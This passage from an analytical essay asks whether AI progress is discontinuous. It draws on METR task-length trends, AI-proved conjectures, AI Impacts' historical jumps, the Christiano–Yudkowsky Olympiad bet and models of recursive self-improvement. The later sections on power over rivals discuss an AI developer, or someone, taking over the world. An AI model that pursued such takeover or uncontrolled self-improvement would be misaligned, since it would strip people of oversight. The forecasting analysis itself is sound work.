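AI systems also settled several famous problems within about two months. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. Refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how long certain logic puzzles must take to solve, appeared at the end of that month. In November, AI-written proofs from Anthropic and then OpenAI showed that VP ≠ VNP, settling a question open since the late 1970s. It is an algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP question, which is still open. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, was proved with AI assistance the same month.

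Before these results, the number of problems this famous that AI had solved was close to zero. A count that starts there will show an enormous jump however smoothly the underlying ability improves. Suppose there are 100 famous problems, most of them similarly hard, and AI's mathematical ability rises by the same amount every year. With difficulties spread in a bell curve whose standard deviation equals one year of progress, and the average problem within reach in year 10, the count would go like this:

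| Year | Ability | Problems solved in total |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7 | 0 |
| 8 | 8 | 2 |
| 9 | 9 | 16 |
| 10 | 10 | 50 |
| 11 | 11 | 84 |
| 12 | 12 | 98 |

Two problems were solved in the first eight years, or one every four years, so the 14 solved in year 9 put the count 55 years ahead of a linear trend. Measured against a trend updated to include year 9, the 34 solved in year 10 are a further discontinuity of 18 years.

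Famous open problems probably cluster like this because mathematicians have already solved the easier ones. An AI system slightly worse than the best human efforts solves none of the remaining problems, but a small improvement may let it solve several.

One new idea can also settle many problems. The local smoothing proof implies, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture about how little room is needed to turn a needle. Rousseau wrote his note on factoring less than 24 hours after the refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis appeared, using some of the same techniques. The proof that 9/4 is the lowest possible exponent relies on companion papers that OpenAI released the same day. Counting ideas instead of theorems would give a smaller total for the autumn, though deciding what counts as a separate idea would take a lot of judgment.

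There is also no obvious way to weight the theorems. If each one counts for the number of years it had been open, the Riemann hypothesis alone counts for 167, more than VP ≠ VNP, the matrix exponent and local smoothing combined.

### Five broader measures

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimates the length of the software tasks that a model can complete about half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single capabilities index. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates the share of the company's own two-to-four-hour research tasks that its agents complete unaided. Revenue measures what customers pay for AI, and output per hour worked measures how productive the whole economy is.

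The last column of the table gives the sudden gain that would equal ten years of progress at each measure's earlier rate.

| Measure | Recent value | Trend | Gain worth ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR task length | About 12 hours (February 2026) | Sped up, no ten-year jump | 140 million-fold |
| Epoch's capabilities index | Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra in the top two places (November 2026) | Probably sped up | Ten times the earlier yearly gain |
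| OpenAI research tasks | 46% (October 2026), up from 23% in March | Only two values | 394 percentage points |
| Anthropic revenue | $17 billion (third quarter of 2026) | Sped up, then slowed | 70 billion-fold |
| US output per hour | Up 2.1% in a year (third quarter of 2026) | No visible change | 22% |

Only the last of these gains is imaginable. On METR's measure, a jump equal to ten years of progress would take AI from 12-hour tasks to tasks that need about 190,000 years of human work. AI Impacts' ten-year threshold is therefore almost useless for AI measures that improve quickly, and a threshold of one year, or even six months, would be more sensible.

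### Task length

Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks of about five hours. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later, reached about 12 hours. In January she had expected about 24 hours by the end of 2026, but by March she thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative.

The usual formula gives the size of this step. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, compared with about 210 days historically. At the faster rate, Opus 4.6 was ahead of the trend by

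$$D = 135 \times \log_2\!\left(\frac{12}{5}\right) - 76 \approx 95 \text{ days.}$$

Based on the historical doubling time, the model arrived about six months early. But the estimate of 12 hours is very uncertain, because METR had few tasks that long and the model could do most of them. The 95 percent interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Based on the faster doubling time, that range puts the model anywhere from two months late to 14 months early.

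The slope of the trend is much better established than any single point on it. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis to allow for errors in the human times, which come from few attempts and sometimes from guesses. Doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every version, while a plausible systematic error could shift the task lengths by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Multiplying every human time by the same number moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length would change the slope. For example, METR might have given its harder tasks to more skilled people, which the reanalysis could not check.

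In a November update, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks requiring judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the results useful. A measure based on tasks with checkable answers can therefore be accurate and still miss much of what researchers do.

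### Has progress doubled in speed?

The strongest recent case for a break in the trend comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's own contribution to AI research probably explains most of the speed-up. Mowshowitz says full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, may be less than a year away on a naive extrapolation, though the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could appear.

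A doubling in speed changes the growth rate, so a field pulls ahead of its old trend gradually. After a year at twice the old rate, it is one year ahead of that trend. Under METR's interval, the lead after a year is between about four months and two years.

Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also says that much of this evidence has several plausible interpretations. Part of the public case is that Anthropic's progress on Epoch's index has been about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. But the index has no natural unit, so this means that real progress is twice as fast only if a point represents the same amount of progress at the top of the scale as lower down.

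Hong (2026), a member of Epoch's staff, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None met the standard expected of an employee, not even the two with the highest scores on the index.

A more direct measure of acceleration is how much faster people work with a better model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster, with each randomly assigned to use Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. The pilot compared only two models on one task, so it doesn't yet establish a trend for judging whether a later model is a sudden jump.

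### Short records and slow averages

The share of research tasks that agents complete at OpenAI has the same problem. It doubled in seven months, but two values can't show what kind of curve the trend follows. A straight line through them reaches 100 percent in early 2028. An exponential curve passes 100 percent in the summer of 2027, which is impossible for a share. The overall share also combines very different kinds of work. In October, agents completed 79 percent of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25 percent of those that involved writing code to serve models. The overall share could therefore change because researchers hand over a different mix of tasks.

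The data on Anthropic's revenue cover slightly more time. Fortune (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...*, reports revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026, compared with $1.4 billion a year earlier. Revenue grew by about 144 percent in the second quarter and 47 percent in the third, which implies about $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second. Compared with an exponential trend from the third quarter of 2025, revenue reached its second-quarter 2026 level about six weeks early and its third-quarter level about six weeks late. A year of data from one company isn't enough to tell whether either deviation is more than ordinary variation. Revenue also depends on prices and on customers switching between suppliers.

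The record for US output per hour goes back to 1947, which is long enough to identify a jump. In *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent...*, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) puts the latest yearly gain at the low end of its range over the past two years. That gain is close to the long-run average of about 2 percent. The economy-wide figure could still hide a large effect in a few industries, as US output might have hidden the effect of Whitney's cotton gin when most people didn't grow cotton.

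## What the historical cases imply for expecting a jump in AI

AI's records are too short to show how often big jumps happen, so forecasters have looked to other technologies for a base rate. Across 38 trends, AI Impacts found 88 discontinuities, each equal to at least ten years of progress at the previous rate. Fourteen were both large and robust, and these came from ten events. Twelve trends, or 32 percent, had at least one large, robust discontinuity. Such discontinuities were rare, at about one per trend per thousand years, but on average they accounted for 14 percent of a trend's total progress.

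### Ten events in twelve trends

The Pyramid of Djoser accounts for three of the 14 jumps because it set the record in three height trends. The *Great Eastern* accounts for two, one in tonnage and one in displacement. Alcock and Brown's flight also accounts for two, one as a way to carry passengers and one as a way to carry weapons. The other seven events account for one jump each: the two telegraph cables, the George Washington Bridge, the atomic bomb, the Paris Gun, the R-7 missile and the superconductor YBCO.

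Adding or merging metrics changes the 32 percent. Ten more variants of explosive energy per kilogram would raise it to 22 trends out of 48, or 46 percent, without any new event. Grouping the trends by case study gives nine out of 21, or 43 percent. The number of events stays at ten in each case, so it is the safer count. But it can't be used alone to calculate a probability, because nobody can list all the events that might have produced a jump and didn't.

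Errors in the data matter less here. If the Italian weather balloon of 1914 rose almost as high as the Paris Gun's shells, nine events and 11 trends remain, or 29 percent.

Selection is a bigger problem because most of the cases looked abrupt to begin with, so 32 percent is something like an upper bound. But AI Impacts followed some trends for only a short period and may have missed jumps outside it. Grace concluded in 2020 that large jumps were more common than she had thought, partly because the project kept finding them where it wasn't looking, though she still thought they were not that common.

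### Fifty technologies from a list

Nuño Sempere had the same selection problem. In *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, he warned that he had noticed the *Great Eastern* because it was surprising, so it was weak evidence of how common such surprises are. He later took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, whose editors probably hadn't chosen them for abruptness. After reading about each one, mostly on Wikipedia, he judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have one and 18 probably didn't.

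Sempere called 12 of the discontinuities big and guessed that a third of them would count as large and robust after a proper investigation. That would be four of the 50 technologies, or 8 percent. He took the one-third from AI Impacts' 32 percent, so his estimate isn't independent of theirs. AI Impacts had already studied seven technologies that he thought might have had big jumps, and it confirmed large, robust jumps in three. That fits his guess, but seven is a small sample. Sempere also suspected that the robustness test excludes real jumps that are poorly recorded, such as the fall in book prices after the printing press.

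For AI, he raised his estimate from about 10 percent to about 30 percent, partly because the language model GPT-3 might have been a jump. He said this adjustment was not principled. Some readers doubted the example because GPT-3's developers had built it to see whether a known trend would continue in a bigger model, and it did.

Applying any of these rates to AI also requires choosing between a rate per year and a rate per data point. AI Impacts found about 0.001 large, robust jumps per trend per year, and 1.4 percent of new data points were such jumps. Suppose an AI metric gets a new record every two months for ten years. Its chance of a large, robust jump in that time is 1 percent by the yearly rate and 57 percent by the rate per data point. The yearly rate seems closer to the truth, because frequent records usually mean small steps, but it comes partly from centuries in which very little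 changed.

The chance of seeing a jump also rises with the number of metrics tracked. If each of 20 independent metrics has a 1 percent chance of jumping in a decade, there is an 18 percent chance that at least one will.

### What exactly might jump

We therefore can't say whether AI progress will be discontinuous without first choosing a metric. Test scores jump most easily, because a test that gives credit only for complete answers can make steady improvement look sudden.

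The cost of getting a task done could jump because of an entry condition. Suppose an AI attempt costs *a*, checking it costs *v* and a fraction *p* of attempts succeed. If the user keeps trying until one works, the average cost is

$$C = \frac{a+v}{p}.$$

Suppose a person charges $400 for a task, while an AI attempt costs $5 and checking it costs $60. The AI's average cost per successful task is $650 at a success rate of 10 percent, $325 at 20 percent and $72 at 90 percent. The AI becomes cheaper than the person at a success rate of about 16 percent, and its cost falls gradually after that.

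Sometimes the only way to check an AI's answer is to do the whole task again. Buyers then have to wait until they can trust the AI without checking its work, at which point the cost drops from $400 to $5. If the cost had been falling by 2 percent a year, this drop would equal more than 200 years of progress at once. Reliability determines when the jump happens, as range did for aeroplanes.

AI Impacts considers a similar argument, that a machine needs a minimum level of every skill a job requires before it can replace a person, and by then it may be far better than people at some of them. For example, a self-driving car safe enough for public roads might be much better than human drivers at noticing bicycles. AI Impacts replies that large jumps are rare even though new processes often replace old ones. It adds that people can usually combine their skills with a machine's before the machine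 replaces them, as drivers do with navigation software, but concedes that it is harder for a human driver to benefit from a computer's speed.

The project's historical cases weaken the first reply. Four of its ten large, robust events were Atlantic crossings, by two cables, an aeroplane and a missile, and each technology had already worked over shorter distances.

AI Impacts has a better argument against jumps in value for money. Suppose guns became a hundred times more useful once their bullets exceeded 500 metres per second. Gun makers would pay almost a hundred times as much to reach that speed, so the first such gun would be far more useful but also far more expensive. Bullet speed would jump, but value for money might not. AI Impacts admits that this argument is mostly theoretical, with the atomic bomb's high price as its main support. The argument also works only if gun makers can foresee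 the threshold and reach it early by spending more.

The share of AI research that AI systems do could rise smoothly while the speed of research jumps. If AI does a fraction *f* of the work in almost no time and people do the rest at their old pace, research speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{1-f}.$$

Eliminating 60 percent of the time the work takes, rather than 50 percent, raises the speed from 2 to 2.5 times the original. Going from 90 to 99 percent raises it from 10 to 100 times. Making one part of a product cheaper did not make the whole much cheaper because the expensive parts remained, but here the part that takes the most time is finally eliminated. If experiments that nobody can shorten take 30 percent of the original time, however, the speed can never exceed about 3.3 times the original.

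### Economic output

Economic output should be the smoothest of these measures, because it averages over many industries and new tools take years to spread. It can still change very quickly without a discontinuity. For example, Christiano's 2018 essay on takeoff speeds defined a slow takeoff as one where world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year.

At 3 percent growth, world output doubles in about 23 years. Doubling it in four years takes 19 percent growth, and one year at that pace equals about six years of earlier progress, which puts output five years ahead of the old trend. Once forecasters have adopted the 19 percent trend, a doubling of output in one year puts it only three years ahead of that trend. Growth could therefore rise from 3 to 100 percent a year without a ten-year discontinuity in the annual figures. *Will AI undergo discontinuous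 progress?* accordingly treats a fast but continuous takeoff as a separate possibility from a discontinuous one.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on the AI Impacts investigation, argued in a 2020 essay that GDP is the wrong metric for judging how soon or how suddenly AI will arrive. He cared most about the point after which people can no longer do much to reduce the risks from AI. He thought this could come before economic growth speeds up, so smooth GDP growth would not be reassuring. For example, an AI system that was very good at research, persuasion or strategy might be dangerous before it did much ordinary paid work.

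In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think people and organisations will set the pace of its effects. For example, AI may find new drugs faster, but clinical trials still take years. Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that even transformative technologies such as electricity are "normal" in this sense. They contrast their view with AI executives' predictions that a century of progress will fit into a few years, which would be close to a large discontinuity in AI Impacts' sense.

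### Power over rivals

The ability to overpower rivals depends on the gap between the leader and everyone else. Suppose one developer is six months ahead and AI capability, on some scale, doubles every year. Its systems are about 1.4 times as capable as its rivals'. If the doubling time falls to a month and the developer keeps its six-month lead, its systems are 64 times as capable. A change in the growth rate can therefore create a huge advantage even if every developer's own progress is smooth.

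The United States had too few atomic bombs in 1945 to make full use of their advantage, but an AI developer can copy a finished system onto every computer it controls. AI Impacts argues that all software can be copied this way, and that each copy normally replaces a program that was only slightly worse. It concludes that copying can make a jump larger but can't cause one.

Grace thought that someone could take over the world without a sudden jump in anything, though she considered that less likely. We have no historical series from which to estimate the odds. Even measuring a capability well might not help much in predicting the outcome, because a small advantage can decide who wins a conflict.

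### Where the forecasters really disagree

Many of these positions are compatible because they concern different metrics. AI could speed up research suddenly, as Yudkowsky thinks possible, while hospitals and courts adopt it as slowly as Kapoor and colleagues expect. Christiano and Yudkowsky's disagreement about the order of events is harder to reconcile. Christiano expects AI to transform the economy for some years before anyone has a system powerful enough to take over, while Yudkowsky doubts there will be such a period.

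AI Impacts reviewed the main arguments for a large jump near human-level AI and found none convincing, though it considers the question open. It starts from what it calls an "extremely low base rate". The assessment, which AI Impacts says it first published in February 2018 and last updated in May 2020, refers to only about five verified jumps of more than ten years, while Grace's April 2020 count has 15 robust ones, ten of them large. "Extremely low" may still be fair for an ordinary trend in an ordinary year, but it poorly describes the 14 percent of progress that came from large, robust jumps.

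AI Impacts would consider further jumps more likely if recent AI progress included a substantial discontinuity on a metric that people had already been working on. The 2026 matrix multiplication result arguably meets both conditions, whichever trend is used. But the matrix multiplication exponent measures progress in mathematics, and the AI systems that lowered it may have been improving steadily.

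### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a prediction they disagreed on that could be checked soon. The best they found was whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest of six very hard problems for school students. In November 2021, Christiano put the chance at 8 percent and Yudkowsky put it at 16 percent or more.

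In early 2022 Christiano recorded both forecasts in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He wrote that if he lost, he would raise his probability of a hard takeoff, a very abrupt rise to powerful AI, from 30 percent to perhaps 50. A gold medal would suggest to him that engineering effort limits AI progress more than the steady growth of models does.

Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 out of 42 points at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, one point short of gold. Experts had to translate the problems into a formal language, and the computation took two to three days. A year later, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reported 35 points from a model that read the problems in ordinary language and finished within the contest's 4.5 hours. The contest's graders marked its solutions. OpenAI announced the same score,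 and Christiano confirmed that the forecast had come true.

*RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reports the first perfect AI score, 42 points. The best AI score therefore rose from 28 to 35 to 42, a gain of seven points a year. Three scores on three different sets of problems are weak evidence of a trend, but they show no jump, whereas the forecast was about a medal, which depends on reaching a cut-off score.

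The AI systems were also lucky with the problems. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) rates the five problems they solved between 5 and 25 on an American Olympiad coach's difficulty scale. The sixth was rated 50, and no system solved it. The contest usually has two hard problems, but this time it had only one. Google had announced two months earlier that its model could solve a problem rated 30, so Epoch AI thought the gold medals showed better reliability rather than a new ability.

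Christiano had also given a 4 percent chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in any of the four contests, and by his definition none did. In 2024, DeepMind's AI solved problem 6, which nearly all the human contestants failed to solve. But under Christiano's rule, problem 3 counted as the hardest that year because it was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra.

By the usual rule for comparing forecasters, when an event happens that one forecaster considered twice as likely as the other did, the odds in that forecaster's favour double. Someone who had trusted Christiano and Yudkowsky equally would now give Yudkowsky two-thirds of their trust. Reaching 99 percent would take about seven such results in a row. If no AI had won gold, the odds would have moved towards Christiano by only about 10 percent.

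Christiano thought even a doubling might be too much, because neither of them had studied the question carefully. He also gave reasons why the forecast was weak evidence about their main disagreement. There was almost no earlier trend to extrapolate, few people had invested in automated theorem proving, and it had little economic importance. His argument for smooth progress applies to economically valuable fields where many people are already working.

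They found it hard to bet on those fields. In a reply to the post, Yudkowsky named events he thought fit Christiano's view better than his own, including a four-year doubling of the world economy before the end of the world. Christiano was willing to bet on rapid growth, but noted that Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the world was ending, in which case it would be hard to collect the winnings.

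### How far AI resembles bombs and ships

AI is much more general than a bomb or a ship, which might make its progress smoother. If gains on 100 different tasks are independent, the average gain varies a tenth as much as the gain on a single task. But one new model can improve performance on many tasks at once. If the correlation between gains on any two tasks is 0.5, the average varies 71 percent as much as the gain on a single task, so most of the smoothing disappears.

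In Sempere's survey, broad technologies were as likely as narrower ones to show big discontinuities. He found them in five of the 21 technologies he considered broad and seven of the 29 narrower ones, or 24 percent of each. But he relied on his own impressions, and a couple of different judgments would change the result.

Spending on AI has grown differently from spending on explosives research, which presumably shot up with the Manhattan Project. If the largest project's budget in a field normally grows 5 percent a year, a project with ten times the previous year's largest budget is about 46 years ahead of the trend. If that budget normally doubles every year, the project is only a little over two years ahead. It would therefore be harder for a secret crash programme to get decades ahead in a field where spending is already growing fast.

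AI may also speed up its own development, which bombs and ships could not do. Yudkowsky has compared this to a nuclear pile that does almost nothing until it reaches critical mass. Grace points out that this comparison is unrelated to the bomb's lead in energy per kilogram, and she sees no obvious equivalent in AI to the gap between chemical and nuclear energy. The bomb's place on the list of historical jumps is therefore little evidence for a chain reaction in AI research.

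Self-improvement could also be explosive without ever appearing on such a list. Suppose AI capability takes a time *T* to double, and each later doubling takes a fraction *q* of the time of the one before. If *q* is less than 1, the total time for all the doublings is

$$T + qT + q^2T + \dots = \frac{T}{1-q}.$$

If the first doubling takes a year and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, capability becomes infinite after two years. Yet no single doubling moves capability more than a year further ahead of the original trend, because each doubling equals a year of progress at the old rate. A ten-year discontinuity would appear only if more than ten doublings happened between two measurements.

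Real progress would run into some limit before then. If each doubling is harder than the last and *q* is above 1, progress slows instead. AI Impacts notes that feedback loops are common but rarely move fast enough to dominate the world, and asks for a strong reason to expect this one to differ. Kapoor and colleagues also take self-improvement seriously, but in their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that AI agents wrote.

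The best evidence would be a series of measurements of *q*. METR estimates that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed, but a single change of pace can't show whether the next doubling will take more or less time.
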